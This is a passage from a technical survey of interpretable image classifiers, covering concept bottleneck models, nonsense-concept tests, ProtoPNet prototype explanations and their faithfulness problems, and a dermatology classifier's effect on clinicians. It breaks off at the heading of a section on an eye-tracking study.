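Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to using CLIP to explain another classifier, such as a specialized model that already works well for a hospital or factory. If CLIP supplies the concept scores, the new model interprets the old one's features using CLIP's measure of similarity, and may also take on CLIP's biases. Sammani and colleagues think this is not very different from replacing the old model with one based on CLIP.

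### Random strings and Roman law

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (March 2026), Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues tested how much the phrases contribute to accuracy. They built label-free models for ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories, from lists unrelated to the images. One list had 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs". Another had words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "magistrate".

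Both models were more than 85% accurate. A model of the same design that used GPT-3's phrases reached about 88%, and a linear classifier on the image features alone reached 91.3%. A model could therefore label a photograph correctly and list "mancipatio" as its main reason.

The explanation is a piece of algebra. Write the image features as a column of numbers, f(x). The concept layer multiplies them by a table of weights, W_c, to get the concept scores, and the final layer multiplies those scores by another table, W_f. The category scores are therefore

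W_f (W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x) = W f(x), where W = W_f W_c

Two linear layers in a row do exactly what one linear layer could do. Suppose W is the best single layer for the task. If W_c has an inverse, a table that undoes it, training can reach W with any concept list by setting

W_f = W W_c⁻¹

Take a classifier with two features, z₁ and z₂, and two categories. Let the best single layer be

dog = 3z₁ + z₂

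cat = z₁ + 2z₂

A photograph with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1 scores 7 for dog and 4 for cat. Now add a sensible concept layer, with ears = z₁ + z₂ and collar = z₂. The photograph scores 3 for ears and 1 for collar. The final layer can recover the original category scores with

dog = 3 × ears − 2 × collar = 9 − 2 = 7

cat = 1 × ears + 1 × collar = 3 + 1 = 4

Replace the list with "mancipatio" = z₁ + 2z₂ and "yeoxs" = z₁ + z₂. These score 4 and 3, and a different final layer gives

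dog = −2 × mancipatio + 5 × yeoxs = −8 + 15 = 7

cat = 1 × mancipatio + 0 × yeoxs = 4

Substituting z₁ and z₂ confirms that the category scores agree for every possible photograph. The first model would print "dog: ears" and the second "dog: yeoxs".

Tapli and colleagues describe such a model as bypassing its bottleneck, but the scores still affect the answer. In the second model, setting "yeoxs" to 0 changes the dog score from 7 to −8, so the model answers "cat". This intervention would correctly show that the prediction depends on the "yeoxs" score, but it would not reveal that the name is arbitrary. The first model has the same weakness, because "ears" is the name of a number that the final layer uses, and the model would have been just as accurate if that number had tracked something else.

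### When the list stops mattering

Exact cancellation requires two linear layers, a final layer that can take any weights, and enough linearly independent concept scores. If "collar" had been 2z₁ + 2z₂, twice the score for ears, both scores would have depended only on z₁ + z₂, and no final layer could have recovered z₁ and z₂ separately.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how many scores are enough. They consider a concept layer with k scores and completely random weights, on top of a classifier with d features. They then ask how closely a final layer can reproduce a linear classifier with weights w. The average squared error is at most

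λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The limit falls steadily as the list grows. The ResNet-50 network that Tapli and colleagues used for ImageNet100 has 2,048 features, so 1,024 random scores would halve the limit and 2,500 would bring it to 0.

Oikarinen and colleagues tried building a list of bird features from ConceptNet, an older database of general knowledge, but it had nothing on species such as the groove-billed ani. The classifier using this list identified only 2.19% of the birds, probably because the list had too few useful phrases.

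Allowing only a few nonzero weights per category (strong sparsity) also prevents the cancellation. In the example with nonsense words, reproducing the dog score exactly takes both weights. If each category could have only one, neither list could do this, and a list with a feature that closely followed the dog score would do better. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed average number of nonzero weights per category. Their model, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects matching a phrase and draws boxes around them. With an average of five nonzero weights per category, it beat earlier label-free models by 4 to 51 percentage points on five datasets.

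Milder restrictions may not help. LaBo allows only positive weights, which rules out the −2 in the example, but its accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same with three different sources of phrases.

Sammani and colleagues avoid training the final layer at all. They set the weight between a phrase and a category to the similarity of the two texts, so no later layer can adapt to cancel the list. The category scores become

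z CᵀC Uᵀ

where z is the image's list of numbers (written as a row), C holds the lists for the phrases and U those for the category names. The phrases stay in the calculation through CᵀC. But Sammani and colleagues also note that if CᵀC is the identity, the table that changes nothing, the result is the original classifier. A long list of unrelated phrases that pointed evenly in all directions would come close to that, up to a constant factor. Fixing the weights therefore doesn't remove the need to test a nonsense list.

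### A non-linear layer and an entropy measure

Tapli and colleagues propose two remedies. The first puts a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, between two linear steps inside the concept layer. Values of −1 and −5 both become 0, and no later layer can recover the difference. The tables of weights on either side of the ReLU can no longer be multiplied into a single table.

With this change, the random strings gave an accuracy roughly 25 points lower than GPT-3's phrases on ImageNet100, and the results varied more from one training run to the next. The ReLU alone reduced accuracy with GPT-3's phrases from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the final layer to imitate a linear classifier that doesn't use concepts raised it to about 85.5%.

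A 25-point drop from around 85% leaves the model with random strings at around 60% accuracy, while guessing among 100 categories would give 1%. The final layer and the second half of the concept layer are still two linear steps in a row, so part of the original problem may remain. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of whether the models trained by imitation leak information about the category.

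Their second remedy checks a list before anyone trains a model on it. For each image, they take the 100 phrases with the highest scores from an image-text model and convert the scores into shares p₁ to p₁₀₀ that add up to 1. They then calculate the entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₀₀ log p₁₀₀)

H is 4.61 if all 100 phrases have equal shares and 0 if one phrase has the whole share. A relevant list should give a low H, because a few phrases should fit an image much better than the rest. The table shows the average H with two image-text models, SAIL and CLIP.

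| List | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB birds, SAIL | CUB birds, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 |

With SAIL, the measure works well on ImageNet100. An entropy of 3.66 corresponds to 39 equally matched phrases, and 4.50 to 90. With CLIP, the relevant list and the Roman-law list score almost the same on ImageNet100, and on birds the Roman-law terms score better than the real bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues report a clear separation across all the image-text models they tried, but their CLIP figures don't support this. They also warn that no single threshold works for every model. Since most label-free models use CLIP, the developers of these models would learn little from this check.

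### Post-hoc models and the meaning of their scores

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adds a concept layer to a finished network without changing the network itself, as Label-Free CBM does. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (June 2026), Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues examine whether each score in such a model measures the concept it is named after. They call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the images of the task. This definition is closer to concept accuracy than to the sense of "faithful" that concerns what a prediction depended on.

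They first repeated the nonsense test with random weights in place of a concept list. As the number of random scores grew, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose toward that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with real concept lists did only slightly better than random ones of the same size. They also prove that if the features vary in only m independent directions, m random scores preserve everything the original classifier uses, even when there are more than m features. This holds even if a reversible non-linear function is then applied to each score, provided the final layer can undo it. The proof doesn't cover a ReLU, which isn't reversible, but it shows that adding a non-linear step doesn't always stop random scores from working.

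The researchers tested the scores themselves on generated pictures of single objects with a known shape, color and texture, such as a red striped square. They then replaced each model's trained final layer with the true rule, which names the object from its shape, color and texture and treats every score as correct.

| Source of the concept labels | Object accuracy, trained final layer | Concept accuracy | Object accuracy, true rule |
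|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 100% | 77% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% wrong at random | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| CLIP | 99% | 56% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (another image-text source) | 100% | 58% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 100% | 85% | 4% |

All six models had similar scores in the first column of results, but the model with labels from CLIP got 44% of the concepts wrong while naming 99% of the objects correctly. With Grounding DINO, the true rule did little better than guessing among the 36 kinds of object, despite a concept accuracy of 85%. Grounding DINO had trouble detecting the features at all, but most features are absent from any one picture, so a model that usually answers "no" is usually right and still useless for naming the object.

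Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The first is that the pictures used to teach the model a concept may differ from those in the task. For example, a model may learn "striped" from abstract patterns and then misjudge a striped square. To estimate this risk, they train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. The closer its error rate is to 50%, the more similarly the network represents the two sets. The estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual concept errors, and a developer can compute it without concept labels for the task.

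The second cause is systematic error in the labels. The third row of the table shows that a quarter of the labels can be wrong with little harm, as long as the mistakes are random. Trouble comes when the errors go along with something the network detects. Suppose an image-text model reports "boat" whenever it sees water. Training then teaches the concept layer to raise its "boat" score for water. In the study's formula, the labels do no harm when

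average of (label − truth) × feature = 0

for every feature of the network. This holds if the labels are correct or if their errors are unrelated to the features.

The study suggests ranking sources of labels by how strongly their errors correlate with the features. The average correlations were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which puts Grounding DINO first even though its model did worst under the true rule. These differences are too small to be a good basis for choosing a source. The test images were simple shapes on white backgrounds, unlike the photographs these programs learned from, so the errors may be smaller on ordinary images. Tests on real photographs by Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that the errors don't disappear.

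### Replacing the list with nonsense

Few developers have true concept labels to check against, but anyone who can train a label-free model can train it again with a meaningless list for comparison. The new run should use the same number of entries, image-text model, concept-layer design and limit on the number of weights. Both layers need retraining so that the final layer can adapt to the meaningless entries. Tapli and colleagues found that results with random strings can vary a good deal, so it is better to use several lists and training runs.

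Testing with both random letters and real but irrelevant words makes sense because image-text models score the two differently. Park's shuffling test is a useful addition because it keeps the real phrases, so odd wording can't explain a drop in accuracy.

The developer should then compare the model's accuracy with the real list to its accuracy with the nonsense list. For the linear models on ImageNet100, these were about 88% and more than 85%, so the high accuracy was almost no evidence that the phrases meant anything. With the ReLU, they were about 85% and 60%. Developers should publish both figures, because users who saw only the accuracy with the real list could not tell the two designs apart.

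## A bird classifier that points to similar patches in training images

ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, explains its predictions with pictures instead of words, so nobody has to name the features it uses. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) use it to identify the birds in CUB. It marks part of a new photograph, such as the bird's head, and pairs it with a patch from a training photograph that it scores as similar. The user is meant to conclude, for example, that the bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head looks like another clay-colored sparrow's.

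Each of these stored examples, called a prototype, is a list of numbers that the model compares with new images. People are shown the prototype as a patch of a training photograph. ProtoPNet learns its prototypes from species labels alone, whereas bottleneck models need labels for named features.

### From photograph to species

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network without its final layer. The network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

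The model compares every prototype with all 49 cells. For each pair it calculates the squared distance d, by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. It then converts the distance to a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of about 3.9, and a squared distance of 3 gives about 0.3. The model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which indicates how strongly the prototype appears somewhere in the photograph.

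The last step is a weighted sum. Early in training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If these were the only two prototypes, the totals would be

clay-colored sparrow = 1 × 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23

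Brewer's sparrow = 1 × 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

The softmax formula, which extends the logistic formula to several categories, turns these totals into probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Later in training, the negative weights shrink toward 0, so the model relies less on reasons like "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one". If those weights were exactly 0, the probability of a clay-colored sparrow would be 0.92.

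The program shows where a match is by enlarging the prototype's 7 by 7 grid of similarities to cover the photograph as a heat map. It then draws a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity.

### Turning a prototype into a picture

Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training objective has a term that pulls at least one patch of each training photograph toward a prototype of its own species. Another term pushes all of the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. At this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that need not correspond to any picture.

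The next stage replaces each prototype with the list of numbers the network computes for the nearest patch in the training photographs of the same species. Each prototype then corresponds exactly to a real patch, which the program can show to users. Finally, training adjusts the weights in the sum.

The replacement could change some predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the leading species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, however, their formula requires a lead of at least 14 points, so it offers no guarantee when two sparrow species have similar scores.

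The table compares ProtoPNet's accuracy on photographs cropped to the bird with that of the same networks without prototypes.

| Underlying network | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Prototypes reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and increased it for the two VGG networks. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a user would then have three sets of prototypes to read. These figures may be slightly too high, because Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, found that the original code let accuracy on the test photographs influence training.

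### Rudin's case for built-in explanations

Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, believes that people should not use black boxes, models too complicated or secret to follow, for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the common practice of building a second model to explain the first. The second model can't match the first in every case, or it could replace the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user doesn't know which.

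An explanation model can closely match another model's predictions without showing the reasons for them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an explanation model could use race to reproduce most of the predictions. The reason given to a defendant would then be race, although the original model never used it.

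Rudin would rather build models that people can follow directly. COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that American courts use, requires more than 130 pieces of information about a person. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. Rudin expects that simple, accurate models exist for many tasks, because a limited set of data usually allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple. She suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

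Rudin uses ProtoPNet as her example for images. She considers heat maps alone inadequate because they show where a network looked but not how it used that region. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. ProtoPNet also shows the patch of a training image that the region resembles, and it uses that resemblance to make its prediction. Rudin writes that its explanations "are the actual computations of the model". If so, there is no second model that would have to be proved faithful to the first.

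This is true of the final sum, which anyone can redo from the similarities. But the inputs to the three rules are ages and numbers of offenses, which a reader understands, while the inputs to ProtoPNet's sum come from an ordinary deep network. The user sees two pictures, not the lists of numbers that the model compared, and has to assume that the model scored them as similar for the reasons she would. She must also trust that the score came from the pixels in the box. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to test claims of built-in interpretability like any others therefore applies here.

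### Patches that look alike only to the network

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the patches it scores as similar look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested each direction with one experiment.

In the first, they took a correctly classified photograph of a bird and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a head. They searched for small changes to the photograph that would make the model match that prototype to a different place, such as the bird's stomach. No pixel value could change by more than about 3% of its range, so the two versions looked the same to people. In the examples they show, the model still named the right species but matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head.

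They repeated this on 200 photographs, and counted an attempt as successful if they could move any of the five best-matching prototypes. They succeeded on 99.5% with a ResNet-18 network and on 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training the models on deliberately altered images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%.

Deliberate changes of this kind can fool most neural networks, and few people would bother to tamper with a bird photograph. The second experiment is more worrying because nobody attacks the model. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which left marks that people hardly notice. A hospital could create a similar pattern by accident if most of its images of one disease came from one machine.

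The three models were 80% to 82% accurate when the test photographs of the same species were also compressed, but only 45% to 50% accurate with the original, uncompressed ones. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the entire loss came from the species with compressed training photographs. If the models started out about equally accurate on both halves of the species, their accuracy on the compressed half must have dropped to roughly 10% to 20%.

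The models had learned to recognize species partly by compression marks in the images, but the explanations showed only heads and wings matched to similar heads and wings. In the collar example, the user could at least learn of a poor reason from the printed word "collar". Here the compression marks are in the patch, but a person looking at it notices only the head.

Randomly compressing training photographs of all species largely solved this problem. Accuracy was about 75% to 77% on the partly compressed test set and 76% to 78% on the original. Similarity scores also became steadier, though not completely steady. However, a developer would have to know about the compression to think of this remedy, and it can't be seen from the patches.

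### Pixels outside the box

A user who sees a box around a bird's head will assume that the similarity score came from the head. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test photograph, they found the best-matching prototype, drew a box around the 10% of pixels where it matched most strongly, and searched for changes outside the box that would lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels in the box, these changes would not affect it.

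The score fell by 23.7% on average. About 13 more prototypes of other species scored higher than the original best match, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The researchers looked for the most damaging changes, so an ordinary change of background would presumably have a smaller effect. Even so, the result shows that the score doesn't depend only on what is inside the box.

They also tried two changes to training. The first covers random rectangles in half of the training images with gray or noise, so that the model learns to work with small areas. The second runs each image through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the hottest area blanked out, and penalizes any difference between the two similarity grids.

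| Training | Fall in the best match's score | Accuracy before changes | Accuracy after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Covered rectangles | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Covered rectangles and penalty | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Sacha and colleagues prefer the version with both changes, which has the most reliable boxes. But covering rectangles alone gives most of the improvement and the best accuracy, and the penalty makes training about 40% slower.

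Carmichael and colleagues explain that the box, drawn around the hottest 5% of the pixels, is misleading because it leaves out most of the pixels that could have influenced the score. A grid cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it, and in a deep network this field is much larger than the cell's own share of the photograph. In most of the networks that researchers have used for prototype models, it covers the whole photograph. The smallest average coverage that Carmichael's team found was about 70%, for VGG-19.

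PixPNet connects each prototype to the exact pixels that can affect it. It calculates the receptive field of every cell in the feature map and outlines that region, instead of stretching a coarse grid over the picture. To keep the regions small, it uses features from networks or layers with smaller receptive fields. The table gives results for four versions on uncropped CUB photographs.

| Underlying network | Average share of the photograph that can affect a cell | Accuracy |
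|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, earlier layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

The most accurate version uses the whole photograph for every cell, so a correct outline would enclose the entire picture. A version with outlines small enough to isolate the head was about six points less accurate.

To compare the two ways of drawing a heat map, Carmichael and colleagues started from random noise and restored the photograph's pixels from hottest to coolest. They counted the pixels needed for the prototype to regain its original score. For the first model in the table, this took 13% of the pixels with the new map and 84% with the old one. The new map is therefore much better at locating the pixels that matter. It still doesn't show what similarity the model detected in them, and a small patch could contain compression marks as easily as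 a large one.

### The matches that an explanation leaves out

PixPNet also simplifies the final sum. A species' total is the unweighted sum of the similarities to its own ten prototypes. Carmichael and colleagues count ten numbers in such an explanation, compared with 4,000 in the original design. But these ten numbers don't show that the other 199 species had lower totals.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two kinds of penguin. One photograph has a similarity of 8 to a royal penguin's beak and much lower similarities to everything else. Its total scores are 115 for royal penguin and 47 for emperor penguin. A second photograph matches the royal beak equally well, but also has similarities of 6 and 7 to an emperor's beak and yellow neck patch. Its totals are 115 for royal and 137 for emperor.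 An explanation that shows only the best match would show the royal beak for both photographs, even though the model classified them differently.

Soria and colleagues then calculated how many prototypes an explanation needs before it guarantees the prediction. Their program lists prototypes from most to least similar. It stops when the prediction would stay the same whatever the similarities of the unlisted prototypes were, as long as none exceeded the lowest on the list. The lists averaged 239 prototypes for CUB, 78 for pets, 25 for a collection of car photographs and about 9 for handwritten digits. The ten best matches were usually enough only for digits.

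This standard is very strict because it covers combinations of similarities that real photographs may never produce. Ten matches could be a fair summary of most predictions without guaranteeing them. Lists for wrong CUB predictions averaged 352 prototypes, compared with 217 for correct ones. Both are too long to read, but Soria and colleagues suggest that a long list could serve as a warning that the model is unsure.

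### Stating why two patches match

A single patch can suggest several reasons for a match. A white pelican's beak might matter for its color or for its shape, and the picture alone doesn't settle which. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, add the reason in words. Their program makes five altered copies of each photograph, with changes to the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. It shifts the colors to change the hue, for example, and bends the image in waves to change the shape. The importance of a characteristic is

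importance = similarity before the change − similarity after it

Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 5 to a prototype. Changing the hue lowers the similarity to 2, and changing the shape lowers it to 4.8. The importance is then 3 for hue and 0.2 for shape, so the program reports that the match is mainly about color. To describe a prototype in general, the program averages these values over all the training photographs, giving more weight to those that match the prototype well. This method intervenes on the input and tests the model's own similarity score instead of relying on how the patches look to a person.

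Some prototypes responded to different features than a viewer might expect. One showed red webbed feet, which could suggest that the model was responding to webbing. In the program's results, hue mattered most and shape very little, and the best-matching photographs of other species also showed red feet. Another prototype seemed to represent a red eye but responded to light and dark stripes around an eye. A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a bird of another color because both had a dotted pattern.

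The program can find only the reasons on its list. It could not discover that a model relied on compression marks unless someone thought to add a sixth kind of change. The five changes also overlap, since smoothing away texture can slightly alter a shape. As a check, Nauta and colleagues compared the general scores from training photographs with those from test photographs. They report no significant difference, but the very small p-values they give would normally indicate one.

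Showing several patches for each prototype also helps narrow down its meaning. A reader who sees red feet with and without webbing can work out that the prototype represents color rather than webbing. Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to each prototype generally showed the same feature, such as the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Prototypes whose nearest patches came from several species usually represented background, and a program could remove them automatically.

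The patches for one prototype may also show two different things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users who find a prototype inconsistent sort its patches into two groups. The model then splits the prototype in two, and the users judge whether each new one is more consistent than the original. This makes the patches easier to interpret, but even when they all show heads, the model may be matching them because they came from compressed files.

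### What people can do with the patches

Several studies have tested whether people understand prototypes, but fewer have tested whether prototypes help them catch mistakes. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 people about a model that learns such parts. They first rated how clearly a set of images showed one shared feature. They then saw a new photograph with four lettered regions and picked the one they thought the model had matched to the prototype. A random guess would be right a quarter of the time. This tests whether people understand what the model uses the patches for. Someone could do well on it and still not know whether the predicted species was right.

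The task follows HIVE, a set of tests that Kim and colleagues ran in 2022 with ProtoPNet and three other methods. In HIVE, which included the harder question, explanations led people to trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and did not help people enough in telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Carmichael and colleagues also cite earlier findings that prototypes do little to improve people's performance.

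*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a program that plays a driving game and explains its actions with similar situations from its past. In a test with two groups of 25 people, the examples helped participants anticipate when the program would fail, though they did not report greater confidence overall. The examples were whole scenes, which may be easier to interpret than a patch of feathers, and participants were predicting how the program would drive instead of checking a species name.

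In medicine, researchers have built many prototype models but seldom tested the explanations. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, examined 101 papers on medical images in detail. Only 26 offered explanations based on parts or similar cases, and only four of them tested whether the explanations were faithful. Le and colleagues treat faithfulness as needing separate evaluation, even though the matches are part of the model's calculation. They also cite a 2025 review of prototype models by Elhadri and colleagues, which lists the lack of standard evaluation and the number and quality of prototypes as open problems.

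## Medical systems that show doctors the findings behind a diagnosis

Doctors can check a system's stated reasons better than most users, because they already know what the findings look like and what they mean for a patient. Two medical systems try to use this knowledge. One examines skin lesions and names the criteria that dermatologists use to recognize melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths. The other labels the tissues in a scan of the retina and makes its diagnosis from the labels. Both were designed to produce these criteria or labels before the diagnosis, as the knee X-ray models do. However, the researchers changed this order in the melanoma system before the study in which its explanations made doctors more accurate.

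### A melanoma classifier that counts criteria

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) describes a classifier that distinguishes melanomas from nevi (moles) in magnified photographs of the skin. It looks for criteria that the researchers compiled from established sources and dermatologists approved. Ten indicate melanoma, such as gray patterns, thick branching lines and black dots at the edge of the lesion. Eight indicate a nevus, such as a single pattern in a single color.

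The network predicts only the criteria. A fixed rule then classifies the lesion as a melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma criteria, and as a nevus otherwise. The researchers chose two because it gave the best balance between missed melanomas and false alarms. Dermatologists already use a checklist that works similarly.

Anyone can use this rule to work out how editing the detected criteria would affect the diagnosis. If the network detects gray patterns and black dots, removing either one changes the diagnosis to nevus. If it also detects thick lines, removing any one of the three leaves the diagnosis unchanged because two remain. An experimenter who deleted one criterion at a time would then wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. The rule also prevents leakage through the exact scores, because it uses only whether each criterion is present.

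The system also outlines where it detected each criterion. It finds the place with Grad-CAM, a method that makes a heat map of the areas that most influenced a score. Dermatologists who advised the researchers complained that colored heat maps hid the lesion, so the system draws a line around the hottest areas instead. During training, the researchers compared each heat map with the area that experts had outlined for the same criterion:

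overlap = 2 × shared area / (heat map area + expert's area)

If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 0.5. Training penalizes the shortfall from 1 and weights this penalty ten times as heavily as the penalty for wrong criteria.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a classifier gets right. On 200 test lesions, their classifier reached 81%, and an ordinary network of the same type reached 80%. Limiting the diagnosis to named criteria therefore does not seem to have reduced accuracy, although a test on so few lesions could miss a difference of several points.

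### Labels from dermatologists who knew the diagnosis

Fourteen dermatologists labeled 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions, all with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. One of them labeled every image and the others labeled 200 to 300 lesions each, so at least two people examined every lesion. The final labels included every criterion that any dermatologist chose.

The researchers told the dermatologists each lesion's diagnosis and asked them to explain it. This kept misdiagnoses out of the labels, but a dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma will probably search until she finds some melanoma criteria. The labels may therefore reflect the diagnosis and include criteria she would not have reported from the image alone. The species-level labels for the CUB birds have a similar flaw.

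One of the nevus criteria, "melanoma simulator", comes close to restating the diagnosis. It applies to a nevus that looks like a melanoma, so a doctor must already know that the lesion is a nevus to use it. One dermatologist chose it for most of the nevi, and it became the classifier's most common reason for calling a lesion a nevus. Many of the doctors who later tested the system disagreed with this criterion.

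Chanda and colleagues used the overlap formula to compare the classifier's list of criteria with those of doctors who did not know the diagnosis. Two lists of two criteria with one in common have an overlap of 0.5. The average was 0.27 between the classifier and a doctor, and 0.28 between two doctors. The classifier therefore agreed with doctors about as little as they agreed with one another, though the researchers call this strong alignment. The overlap was 0.46 when the classifier and the doctor both diagnosed melanoma, and 0.23 when both diagnosed a nevus.

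The classifier's regions overlapped somewhat more with the areas that clinicians marked, scoring 0.48 compared with 0.39 for the ordinary network. Its heat maps were also far more concentrated inside the lesion. The researchers conclude from this that the ordinary network had learned more false associations, such as relying on the surrounding skin. That is plausible, but the heat maps are weak evidence for it, because training explicitly rewarded the classifier for heat maps that fitted the experts' outlines.

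The researchers also scrambled the pixels that the heat maps marked as important and measured how much the classifier's scores changed. This directly tests whether the scores depend on the marked regions. It can't test the names, because scrambling a gray area that contains black dots removes both the gray and the dots.

### How the criteria affected 116 clinicians

In 2022, Chanda and colleagues tested the system on 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each diagnosed the same 14 lesions, plus one repeat, in three phases at least two weeks apart. Nobody told them the lesions were the same. In the first phase they worked alone, choosing criteria and marking regions as well as giving a diagnosis. In the second they saw the classifier's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its criteria and outlines.

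The clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% when they worked alone and 72.3% when they saw the classifier's diagnosis. Adding the criteria raised it only to 73.2%, a further increase that could easily be due to chance. The table compares the two phases with AI. Its averages for confidence and trust combine figures that the researchers report separately for predictions the classifier made with high and low certainty.

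| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with criteria and outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the classifier's diagnosis (1 to 10) | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Agreement with the classifier | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Average confidence and trust both rose significantly, but each by only about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The researchers report these increases as about 12% and 18%, probably because they averaged the percentage changes for individual images, where a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100%.

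The criteria thus made clinicians more confident in their own judgment but not measurably more accurate. Clinicians also did not adjust their trust to the classifier's confidence. The system showed them whether it had found strong or only weak evidence for a criterion, but their average trust was 6.95 when its confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low.

Their trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the classifier, averaging 7.55 over both phases when they did and 4.8 when they did not. When both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians also tended to trust the classifier more if it named criteria they had chosen in the first phase, though the correlation was only 0.23. For nevi the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because of the criterion "melanoma simulator". Doctors seem to trust a system more when it gives the reasons they would have given, so they are responding to how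 plausible the reasons are rather than how faithful they are.

Experienced users of dermoscopy, the technique that produces these magnified images, tended to benefit more from the criteria. Clinicians who rarely used it were the most accurate group when they saw only the diagnosis, but their accuracy fell the most when they also saw the criteria. This fits Doran and colleagues' observation that the same symbols may satisfy one user and not another, since a term like "polymorphous vessels" is of little use to someone who seldom looks for them.

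### The eye-tracking study

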